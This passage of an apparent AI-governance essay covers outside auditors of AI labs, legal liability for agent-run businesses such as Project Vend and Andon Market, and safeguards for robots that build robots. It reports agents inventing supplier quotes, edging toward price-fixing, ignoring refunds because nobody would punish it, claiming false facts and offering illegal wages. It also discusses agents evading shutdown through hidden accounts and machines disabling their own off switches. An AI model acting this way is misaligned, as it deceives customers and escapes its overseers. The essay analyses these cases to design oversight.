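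- Developers would share information about trends and risks in research automation. Congress would legislate on transparency, including how companies manage these risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing institute, would get at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials and developers directly. It would also write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.
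- CAISI and industry would jointly lead a consortium to build verification technology, meaning ways to check what AI chips are doing without having to trust their owner. The consortium would run hardware testbeds and prize competitions, and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.
- Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor AI computing without the owner's cooperation.

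If a technical expert costs the government $400,000 a year with overheads, $84 million would pay for 210 of them. That many would make a real inspectorate, compared with six people at one company. However, CAISI would have to spend much of the money on computing and its other work.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the proposals in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), comparing the current situation to driving a car with an accelerator but no brake and hardly any instruments. The blueprint is much better on monitoring AI development than on stopping it. It suggests incentives to move resources away from dangerous research once a threshold is passed, but none of its 23 recommendations includes a power to order a company to stop. The researchers reasonably worry that a regulator could be misused, and a power to halt training would be an obvious one to misuse. Limiting that power to a few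 weeks and allowing quick court review would reduce the danger.

### Capture, secrets and lack of expertise

Inspectors can become too close to the companies they inspect. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that publishes something damaging might not be invited back. This hasn't obviously made METR less critical. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR criticized the sample size, framing and coarse questions of the staff survey behind the company's argument, and it still got deeper access afterwards. But a company can easily grant access when the findings do it little harm, and no report under this arrangement has yet threatened a major release.

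Government inspectors don't automatically solve this. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within days in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, who had legal powers and decades of experience. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors hadn't fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't made it fix the problems they did find fast enough. An inspector therefore needs deadlines after which a serious unresolved finding has consequences.

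Giving outsiders access to secrets creates a different risk, because each of them is another target for thieves. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents. In March 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and used it to spend a substantial amount of credits. In May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. That attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive in either case, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

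This is a good reason for evaluators to work on the developer's own machines, as METR's team at Anthropic does, instead of taking copies home, but not to keep them out. A developer already trusts many employees with the same information, and six more people on company laptops add little to the danger.

The lack of expertise is the hardest problem to fix quickly. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against standards that accountants have debated for generations. Cotra worries that talk of auditing AI developers puts "the cart before the horse", because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor could certify that a company followed its own policy without learning whether the policy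 makes anyone safer.

That limits what a certificate can mean, but inspectors can establish many useful facts without a theory of how AI might escape control. They can check whether a log is complete, whether an alert reached a person, whether a stop order worked and how long it took, and whether the private report matches the public one.

Few people can do even this work well, and governments draw on the same small group as the companies. METR partners with the UK AI Security Institute and gives the European AI Office technical help, so a mistake in its methods could spread to the bodies that should catch it. This gives governments a practical reason to fund their own examiners with their own methods, even if those examiners begin by learning from METR.

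## Legal responsibility for systems that run their own affairs

Outside examiners and frontier AI laws cover only a few developers. An agent that manages itself could just as easily belong to an airline or a one-person shop, which inspectors are unlikely to visit. Those agents come under ordinary private law, which settles who owns something, who must keep a contract and who pays for damage. Private law handles AI agents better than people often assume, as long as a person or company with some money is responsible for them.

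### A shop that pays for its own servers

Suppose a graphic designer forms a limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form in which the owners normally risk only what they put in. She deposits $5,000 in the company's bank account and gives an AI agent the login. The agent draws posters, sells them online, pays a firm to print them, and rents the servers it runs on.

| What the agent does | Who owns what | Who is bound | Who can switch the agent off |
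| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draws a poster | The company owns the money; possibly nobody owns the drawing, since American copyright needs a human author | Nobody yet | The designer |
| Sells a $40 poster for $30 by mistake | The customer owns the poster | The company | The designer |
| Rents a server | The hosting firm owns the server | The company | The designer or the hosting firm |
| Hires a freelancer to answer complaints | The freelancer owns the work, unless the contract transfers it | The company | The designer; the freelancer can only quit |
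| Opens a second hosting account with a new password | The second hosting firm owns that server | The company, in most cases | Only the second hosting firm, until the designer finds out |

A company is bound by the deals its AI agent makes because the law treats the agent as the company's tool. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) points out that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, validates transactions made by software without making the software a legal person. A sale can therefore be valid even if no human saw the order.

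After its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system has yet received legal personhood.

The weak point is switching the agent off, because the designer can stop it only through accounts she knows about. If she loses interest, nobody else has a reason to check on it. If the agent costs $200 a month to run, her $5,000 keeps it going for 25 months without a sale. If it also earns $200 a month, it can run indefinitely, and the hosting firm sees only that the bills are paid on time.

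### How well agents run a business

In early 2025 the poster shop would probably have gone bankrupt. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the fridge and played the wholesaler. The agent could search the web, set prices and message customers. It was good at finding suppliers, but it didn't take up an offer of $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks, sold metal cubes below cost, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also falsely claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person, giving the fictional home address of the Simpsons as the location.

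Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that newer models, better tools and fixed procedures largely eliminated the loss-making weeks in the second phase, though humans still checked every purchase. Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, which approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which is a good reason not to make a second AI the only supervisor.

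The agents handled the law worse than they ran the shop. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 US law prohibits. Claudius also offered a staff member a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. A colleague intervened both times to stop them. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recounts that when Wall Street Journal reporters took over a similar kiosk with $1,000, the AI bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

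Simulations allow a fairer comparison between models. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers by email, haggle with them, deal with late deliveries and pay a daily fee of $2. A run ends early if the model can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had $8,018. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times the leading score.

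Higher profits haven't always come with better conduct. Andon Labs also runs a competitive version of its vending test, in which several agents sell at the same location. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law, but later moved towards similar deals anyway. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six runs, and in one of them it reasoned that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. The customers were simulated, and a model that suspects this may behave differently with real ones. But a designer who told her agent only to make money would be giving it an instruction similar to the one in the test.

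Andon Labs also opened a real shop in San Francisco in April 2026, Andon Market, which an agent called Luna manages. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) says Luna got $100,000 and a corporate credit card, while the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. After about five months, slightly more than $60,000 remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The AI itself had cost around $20,000. Revenue was about the same, or roughly $4,000 a month, which didn't cover the rent.

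The legal arrangements at Andon Market are much more conventional than headlines about an AI boss suggest. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that the shop belongs to a subsidiary of Andon Labs, which also formally employs the staff. When a worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna, the AI manager, recommended dismissal, but only after the lab prompted it to look up its own attendance policy. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs has also had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

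That is roughly how a responsible owner should behave, but other owners may be less attentive. In September 2026 Andon Labs launched Pion, a platform that lets outsiders hand a business to agents with access to email, phone and banking. *Andon Labs lance Pion* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the risks of uncontrolled autonomous businesses and calls automated monitoring its top priority. Pion still has a waiting list. An online poster shop would avoid the rent and most of the wages that caused Luna's losses, so it could break even well before a physical shop does.

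### A company with nobody in it

The poster shop has an owner, even if she stops paying attention, but Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued for more than a decade that a business like it could run without one. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested that a company without members would suit software that holds its own money. The designer would write an operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC, saying that the company does whatever the agent decides. She would then resign as its only member. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, explained that this might work because an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to the state of an algorithm. The agent would not be a legal person, but it would control one that could own property, sue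 and sign leases.

One obstacle is that an LLC normally needs members. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that the uniform act on which many states base their LLC laws lets a company continue without members for 90 days, after which it normally has to wind up. Bayern's workaround uses two companies with the same operating agreement. The designer makes each company a member of the other and then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, so the 90-day period never starts, but neither has a human member.

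Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that American statutes and case law don't support a permanently memberless company, but he accepted the two-company version as a loophole. Bayern (2019) answered that an LLC with no members differs little from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. He also noted that American states generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, so one permissive state would be enough. In Cambridge Blog's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he said the technique already works but conceded that everything in law is open to dispute.

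The closest real cases are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run partly on blockchain software and whose members usually vote with digital tokens. In 2021, Wyoming let DAOs register as LLCs, even if an algorithm managed them, as long as someone could still update the software. Its 2024 law for non-profit DAOs requires at least 100 members. So even lawmakers who wanted to help these organisations required people to be involved, or at least able to intervene.

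Courts have also looked for people to hold responsible. The founders of the trading platform that became Ooki DAO had handed control to token holders, partly to put it beyond regulators' reach. In 2023 a federal court in California held that the DAO was a "person" that the regulator could sue, and ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut its website. In 2024 another judge there let a lawsuit proceed on the theory that large investors in a different DAO were its partners and could be personally liable. These rulings suggest that the designer couldn't count on escaping responsibility by resigning. But nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO, and a judgment against a company with no people and no reachable money may achieve little.

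The law professor Lynn LoPucki argues in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies without human controllers would greatly worsen the threat from AI and could operate beyond the effective reach of regulation. They would be hard to regulate partly because many states' LLC laws don't require companies to disclose their owners, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes. Banks are a practical barrier to such companies, because American rules have generally required banks to identify at least one individual who controls a company before opening an account for it. An agent that uses only cryptocurrency could avoid that check.

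An AI system could also lose its owner without anyone planning it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* imagines a corporation whose tool, Orphan AI, searches patent records for gaps between existing inventions. The tool works for the corporation at first but later transfers patents to a new entity. Although everybody can trace where the tool came from, its origin alone doesn't give it an owner.

Some states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law bars granting personhood to AI, animals or rivers. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. These laws would stop a judge from declaring the poster agent a person, but they don't clearly address Bayern's technique, in which the legal person is an ordinary company.

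Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, is better targeted. It would also bar AI from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager, and would make owners or users responsible for harm. It was before a House committee in late 2025 and will lapse at the end of 2026 if the legislature hasn't passed it by then. Its ban on AI managers is so broad that it might cover Andon Market, even though a human company takes responsibility for everything there. A narrower rule would require every company run by an agent to have a human who can stop the agent.

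### Supervision in financial firms

The National Law Review proposes a long-standing rule for brokers as a model for AI. Under that rule, a firm remains responsible for its automated systems, names the people who supervise them, and can't escape liability by blaming the software. For a highly autonomous system, the named person would need the authority to pause it and enough understanding to know when. Written procedures would say how the firm monitors the system and when a human reviews its actions. The duties would grow with autonomy, so an agent that drafts emails would need very little supervision.

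The American rules also require automatic limits. Since 2011, a broker with direct access to a stock exchange has had to block orders that exceed preset financial limits before they reach the market. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Before trading opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault, but nobody acted on them. Regulators fined Knight $12 million.

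Knight had supervisors and procedures, so those alone aren't enough. For the poster shop and anything larger, a reasonable minimum has six parts:

- A named person answers for the agent and can stop it. If she leaves, a successor takes over or the agent shuts down.
- Each agent has an identifier that banks, hosting firms and customers can trace to the company and that person.
- A record of the agent's payments, contracts and messages goes somewhere the agent can't edit.
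- The bank enforces a spending limit across all copies of the agent.
- Insurance or a bond, money set aside in advance, pays people whom the agent harms.
- The agent's permission to operate ends on a fixed date unless the named person renews it.

Without the identifier, a hosting firm that spots an attack from one of its servers may not know whom to call. The forgotten shop runs for 25 months or longer if it has no end date. The spending limit has to cover all copies because an agent with its own limit of $200 a day could otherwise start 40 copies and spend $8,000 a day. If someone checks the accounts once a week, a combined limit of $200 a day caps unnoticed spending at $1,400.

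That figure is a good guide to how large a bond should be to cover bad purchases, but not other harm. An agent could spend a dollar on a server and use it to break into a hospital's network. The insurance has to cover such damage, and it may be hard to buy. In late 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims arising from AI. If no insurer will cover an agent at a price its owner can pay, that is evidence that the risk is high, though insurers may also refuse because they have no claims history.

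Identifiers are the least settled part. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed them in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), together with activity logs and real-time monitoring. But unlike a car, an agent can switch to a different model, split into copies or hand work to other agents, and it isn't obvious when it becomes a new one. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of legal entity, the "A-corp", which could own things, act in its own name and count as a single actor however often its parts changed. This solves the problem of identifying an agent as it changes, but the law would also need a rule that a human remains responsible. Without one, the A-corp could become a more convenient version of Bayern's empty company.

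All six parts rely on banks and hosting firms to refuse agents that lack them. An owner determined to evade the rules could use cryptocurrency and a host in another country. The requirements would still cover ordinary businesses, where neglect is probably more common than bad intent. They should be light for a shop with a $200 limit, or owners will stop declaring that an agent is in charge.

### Contract and property rights for AI

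The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that tying every agent to a human owner could make a conflict more likely. They consider AI systems that are capable enough to threaten people and have goals that people didn't intend. If the law treats such a system as property, its owner can switch it off or retrain it at any time, so it has a reason to strike first. People know this, so they have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein propose giving these systems limited rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. A system could then gain more by trading with people over many years than by fighting them.

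A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose peaceful trade gives the AI *v* a year, and it values each year at a fraction *δ* of the year before. An attack succeeds with probability *p* and yields *W*, and a failed attack yields nothing. The AI does better by trading if

*v* / (1 − *δ*) > *pW*.

Without rights, *v* is zero, and an attack looks worthwhile at any chance of success. With *v* = 10 and *δ* = 0.9, peace is worth 100 to the AI. If a successful attack yields 1,000, the AI prefers peace when its chance of winning is below 10%. So rights can help, but least with the most dangerous systems, which have a high chance of winning. Those systems might also need less from people, which would reduce *v*.

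Rights such as owning property are of little use to a system that its owner can delete at any time, so the proposal leads towards limits on shutdown. Shutdown is the safeguard people would most need if they had misjudged the system's goals. A system that owns property can also spend it on servers and copies of itself, which raises *p*.

Evidence from current agents is mostly inconclusive. In the vending simulation, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two by GPT-5.6 Sol. But many of those truces were price-fixing schemes that no court would enforce, so they are weak evidence of how the model would treat a lawful contract. The unpaid refunds are more relevant, because Opus 5 had noticed that nobody would punish it for ignoring them. That partly supports Salib and Goldstein's view that AI systems should have assets a court can take away. *From Slaves to Synths* similarly argues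 that liability is an empty formality if the "person" who owes the damages owns nothing.

A bond gives victims that money without giving the agent any rights, and somebody can still switch the agent off. It wouldn't give a hostile system a reason to stay peaceful, since the money belongs to a human. But when an agent running a shop offers illegal wages and forgets its own attendance policy, compensating victims is more urgent than deterring hostility. The case for rights would become stronger if evaluators found systems with stable goals of their own that kept bargains that put them at a disadvantage, even when they could break them without consequences. Legislators could test property rights with small, capped accounts that expire, because such rights are much harder to withdraw than to grant.

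## Factories and robots that make more machines

An AI agent that runs a business can rent another server in minutes, but it can't make one. People still build and staff the factories that make hardware. How long those factories will need people depends on production closure, the share of a machine's parts, materials and work that a system of machines can supply for itself.

### The lunar factory

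The classic study of closure dates from the summer of 1980, when a NASA-sponsored team at the University of Santa Clara used von Neumann's ideas about self-copying machines to design a factory that would land on the Moon and build more of itself. The design, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), starts from a 100-ton "seed."

In Freitas and Zachary's (1981) design, robots would strip-mine the soil around the site, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, casting machines and lasers would turn these into parts, and more robots would assemble the parts. Solar cells on a light roof would supply the power. In one working year, the seed factory would make 100 tons of its own components, enough for a second seed factory.

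To make more machines without help, a factory needs closure of matter, energy and information, which means it has to make all its parts, generate enough power and control the whole process. It also has to make enough parts, fast enough. A plant that can make only one gearbox a month still depends on a supplier if it needs more.

The study's often-quoted closure range of 90–96% came from earlier designs for space factories that did not copy themselves. The other 4–10% were "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. At that rate, each new 100-ton seed would need 4 to 10 tons of parts from Earth.

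The last few percent of closure are so expensive because the factory has to process much more lunar soil to reach them. The team calculated how much soil a factory would need for each kilogram of product, using three mixes of materials. All three reached 90% closure with 2 to 14 kilograms. Reaching 100% took 45 kilograms for the lunar design, which used only 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry. Anyone paying for such a factory would probably stop at 90–95% and import the rest.

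Percentages by weight understate this dependence. A robot's processors may weigh only a few grams, but the robot cannot work without them.

The team thought complete closure was possible in principle, but partial closure looked more practical in the near term. Nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be. *Are self-replicating machines feasible?*, a later paper, returns to the lunar design but sets aside practical problems such as dust. It found only a few engineering efforts to review.

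In 1980, the factory would have lacked much of the information it needed to run itself, and the team considered having computers or human operators on Earth direct it. AI is now closing that gap much faster than anyone is finding ways for such a factory to make all its own parts.

### Robots that build robots

Robots have helped to build robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced plans for a plant where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention". Fanuc expected the plant to have 100 supervisors and produce output worth $70 million in its first year. By the early 2000s, Fanuc was making about 50 robots a day and could leave production running unattended for up to 30 days. Engineers call this "lights-out" manufacturing because no one inside needs light to work.

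A lights-out factory can still have low closure. Fanuc's suppliers delivered the chips and metal, and its managers decided how many robots to make.

For current output, Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, give estimates for the research group Epoch AI:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
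| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Robotic arms already help to make other robots, yet production of the arms takes eight years to double. Using robots to build robots doesn't produce fast growth by itself, because growth also depends on demand. Humanoid production is growing faster, but from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the machines can't yet do much useful work.

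Companies have announced capacities well above this output. Agility Robotics has set a target of 10,000 humanoids a year for its RoboFab plant, which Denain and Rivière estimate was making 150 to 500. Another American company, Figure, said in March 2025 that its first production line would be able to make up to 12,000 a year, and that it planned to have its own humanoids work there. If both plants had run at these capacities in 2025, they would have made 22,000 humanoids, more than the estimated world output.

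The evidence for AI in chip design is also mixed. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the blocks of a chip at least as well as human experts, and Google has used the method for its own AI chips. A group at the University of California, San Diego, later found that older methods often did better. Google objected that the group had not trained the system properly. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had simplified an arithmetic circuit, and that Google had put the change into a forthcoming chip. AI has contributed to chip design, but better designs don't shorten the years it takes to build a chip factory.

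For humanoids, the scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint that reduce speed to increase force. Denain and Rivière assume six planetary reducers per robot. The world makes about 3 million a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year even if nothing else used them. If humanoid output keeps doubling at its recent rate, it would reach that limit in about two and a half years.

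### When a supplier sets the pace

Suppose a fleet of 10,000 robots builds more robots and doubles every year. After ten years it has 10,000 × 2¹⁰, or about 10 million. Now suppose the fleet can't make its own chips, and outside suppliers provide enough for only 200,000 new robots a year. To double, the fleet has to add as many robots in a year as it already has, so it can keep doubling only until it reaches 200,000, which takes log₂(20), or about 4.3 years. From then on it grows by 200,000 a year, reaching about 1.3 million ten years after the start.

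The limit moves if the robots learn to make some of the chips:

| Chips each new robot needs from outside | New robots a year at the limit | Doubling ends after | Fleet after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of them | 200,000 | 4.3 years | 1.3 million |
| Half | 400,000 | 5.3 years | 2.3 million |
| A tenth | 2 million | 7.6 years | 6.7 million |
| A hundredth | 20 million | 11 years | 10 million |
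| None | No limit | Never, for lack of chips | 10 million |

The imported part is therefore the best point of control. Its supplier can slow the fleet's growth without understanding how the robots work. But every halving of the imported share gives the fleet only one more year of doubling, so the supplier's control fades gradually and disappears at full closure. A government that watched only the size of the fleet could not distinguish the last two rows for the first ten years.

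A good part to control is hard to make and hard to replace. Reducers are a poor choice in the long run because their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres, they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand surged. Advanced chips are much better, and governments could also use them to limit AI training.

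Stockpiles weaken this control. A site with two years' supply of chips could keep growing for two years after deliveries stopped, and the robots already built would keep working after that.

Closure also depends on where one draws the boundary. The NASA team pointed out that the human-run economy as a whole already makes all its own machines. A robot factory that buys chips from a separate company has an outside supplier that can refuse to sell. If robots also run the chip factory, the mines and the power stations, the wider system may have no outside supplier, even though each site still imports most of what it uses.

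### The industrial explosion

Some researchers think this could happen quickly. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, describes an "industrial explosion" in three phases. First, AI directs human workers so that existing factories produce more. Robots then take over the physical work and build more robots and factories. In the last phase, machines build products with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software, partly because a second factory adds output even without new ideas.

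The most useful estimate concerns the middle phase. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* presents work by Damon Binder based on input-output tables, which show how much of each industry's output other industries use. Binder uses the tables to estimate how fast the whole system could grow by turning its output into more machines if labour were free. The resulting doubling time is roughly a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* puts the doubling time of today's economy at about 15 years. Over a decade, the economy would grow about a thousandfold at Binder's rate and 1.6 times at today's.

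The estimate assumes robots that can do whatever workers do. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that artificial general intelligence would lead to such robots, because an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. It adds that current systems are not close to that ability. The argument is reasonable for the control software, but the robots' hands would still have to be manufactured. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers adopted similar designs, demand for gear reducers could triple or more.

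Davidson and MacAskill also make a case for doubling times of a week, which is much harder to believe for anything like a present-day factory. The main obstacle is construction time. If a factory makes *a* factories' worth of equipment a year, and each new factory takes *τ* years to build, the growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* × e^(*gτ*) = *a*.

If each factory produces four others a year (*a* = 4) and construction is instant, output doubles about every two months. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The doubling time rises to about six months with nine-month construction and about ten months with two-year construction. To double output every week with nine-month construction, each factory would have to produce about 20 trillion others a year. Weekly doubling therefore requires machines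 that can start working within days of being ordered. For this reason, Binder expects builders in a fast-growing economy to prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure.

Even wartime production has come nowhere near doubling every week. During the Second World War, the annual growth of American fighter production rose from 1.25 times to 2.8 times, or a doubling about every eight months, and synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry. If demand for capable robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the expansion and mostly leave out robots building robots, so these figures describe the years before any explosive growth.

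Energy and materials matter later. If a robot uses 500 watts on average, 10 million robots need 5 gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Ten more doublings would bring the fleet to 10 billion robots, which would use more electricity than the whole world now generates. At 60 kilograms each, they would weigh 600 million tonnes, about a third of a year's steel production. Binder doesn't think scarce raw materials are a hard barrier, and for ordinary metals this estimate is consistent with his view. Electricity looks like the tighter limit, unless the robots also build power stations.

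Other critics think the estimates are too cautious. *The industrial explosion* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2025) treats the fastest biological reproduction as an upper limit on speed, but one reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design. David Manheim objected that the paper's estimate for AI-directed workers assumes that ability is normally distributed, when the best workers may be many times better than average.

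Annual doubling is theoretically possible but would need robots that nobody has built yet. The safeguards should still be ready before those robots exist, because adding them to a few sites is far cheaper than adding them to an industry that has grown a thousandfold.

### A threshold for physical machines

A system crosses the threshold for self-management when it can change the limits people have placed on it. A sensible physical threshold extends this to factories, where the limit that matters most is the number of machines. A site crosses it when its machines can add to their own number, or change the design of the next generation, without a person's decision. Fanuc's plant was below this threshold because managers set the production target. NASA's lunar seed would have been above it if it had run fully autonomously. Four preconditions should be in place before a site crosses the threshold.

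**A person approves each new generation of design.** Exact copies can be built in batches up to an approved number, but any change to the design needs a new approval. The NASA team warned that a machine that concentrated on copying itself and neglected its other tasks could come to dominate the population. Suppose one robot in 1,000 has this fault, and the faulty robots double in number every year while the others double every two years. The faulty robots make up half of the fleet after 20 years, or after 20 months if the doubling times are one month and two months.

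**The machines depend on a part they can't make.** The NASA team's version was a "mule" factory, which makes useful products but lacks some software or process it needs to copy itself. The team immediately saw that people would sell illegal kits to restore the missing ability. A chip from a distant factory is harder to smuggle in as a kit than software is.

**Somebody outside the site counts and registers the machines.** The supply of the imported part provides a check on the count. If a site has received chips for 200,000 robots, but the register and storeroom account for only 194,000, an inspector should look for the other 6,000. A built-in limit on the number of generations, which the NASA team also proposed, would help as long as the machines can't edit it.

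**People can stop the whole site from outside.** The NASA team planned a remote signal that would cut the main power line. They thought this would be fairly easy for a large factory with one central power supply, and harder for swarms of perhaps thousands of small machines. Robots with batteries could keep going for hours after the power went off, so the stop signal has to reach them by radio too, and they should halt if they lose contact.

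The team also asked what kind of machine could find and disable its own off switch. They concluded that it would at least need to be able to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and rebuild its own hardware. AI agents now routinely write programs, and a repair robot is designed to take machines apart, so the switch belongs somewhere the robots can't reach, such as a substation outside the fence.

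Each precondition covers something that the others miss. Requiring approval doesn't reveal unapproved machines, and counting machines doesn't stop them. Being able to stop them helps only if someone notices a problem. The imported part limits the damage if the other three preconditions fail.

### The Foresight guidelines

People tried to write rules for self-copying machines long before anyone could build them. In February 1999, the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, on molecular manufacturing, which means building products molecule by molecule. According to the Foresight Institute, the participants included Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had popularised the idea. The fear was that tiny replicators might escape and consume the natural world, a scenario known as "grey goo". Freitas and Merkle (2004), in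 *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, cite an analysis of the five abilities such a device would have to combine: moving around, protecting itself, carrying its own instructions, breaking down whatever it found, and building copies from the result.

The main rule in the Foresight Institute's draft guidelines of June 2000 was that replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. To ensure this, the draft suggested that devices could depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, wait for broadcast instructions before copying themselves, or stop working on a set date. The guidelines also called for audit trails and a way to trace replicating systems.

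These measures closely match three of the four preconditions for factories. The broadcast idea is particularly useful now. Freitas and Merkle recommend it as a main way to make a replicator safe, because the instructions stay outside the machine. Many robots could work similarly, with the AI model on a remote server that refuses requests from unregistered units. This safeguard fails if the robots carry a copy of the model, which they may need to react quickly.

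The guidelines were never really tested. Most scientists doubted that self-copying molecular machines would arrive for decades, if at all, so the rules constrained almost nobody. Version 4 turned them into scorecards that let developers assess themselves. Self-assessment might be adequate for a technology that doesn't exist, but a robot maker under competitive pressure would need an outside examiner.

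### What machinery law covers

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* says there is no transitional phase, so manufacturers must follow the old directive until 19 January 2027. The new regulation is meant to protect people's health and safety and, where appropriate, animals, property and the environment.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and another covers machines with such systems built in. An example would be a camera system that has learned to recognise people and stops a robotic arm when somebody comes too close. Both categories apply only if the learning system performs a safety function. A robot could use machine learning to plan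 all of its work and still fall outside them if a conventional sensor handles the emergency stop.

The regulation covers machines that make machines, though probably by accident. A company that builds machinery for its own use counts as the manufacturer, so a robot built by other robots needs the same paperwork as one from a shop. According to EU-OSHA, the manufacturer has to draw up a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. A person or company is therefore legally responsible for every new robot. Baker McKenzie notes that anyone who modifies a machine will also have to assess the risk, which would presumably apply to a company whose robots rebuild each other.

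But the rules apply to a machine's design and condition, not to how many there are. Taylor Wessing (2023) describes one of the stricter procedures, in which an outside body examines a type of machine. If the type passes, the manufacturer can make any number of them. A new design may need another examination, so the regulation partly meets the first precondition for the listed categories. Manufacturers can assess most other machines themselves.

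The international standards for robots have the same gap. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the work areas around them, including emergency stops, guards and safe contact with people. ISO 13482 covers service robots that help people directly. Both protect a worker near a robot, but neither addresses who decided to build the robot, limits how many a site may have, or requires a switch that stops all of them from outside the site.

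Lawmakers could fill this gap with a short amendment to existing rules, because machines in the EU already carry identifying markings and have a legally responsible manufacturer. The amendment could require any site where robots build robots to report how many it has made, stay within an approved number, and show an inspector that the outside switch works.

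## Rival companies and rival states

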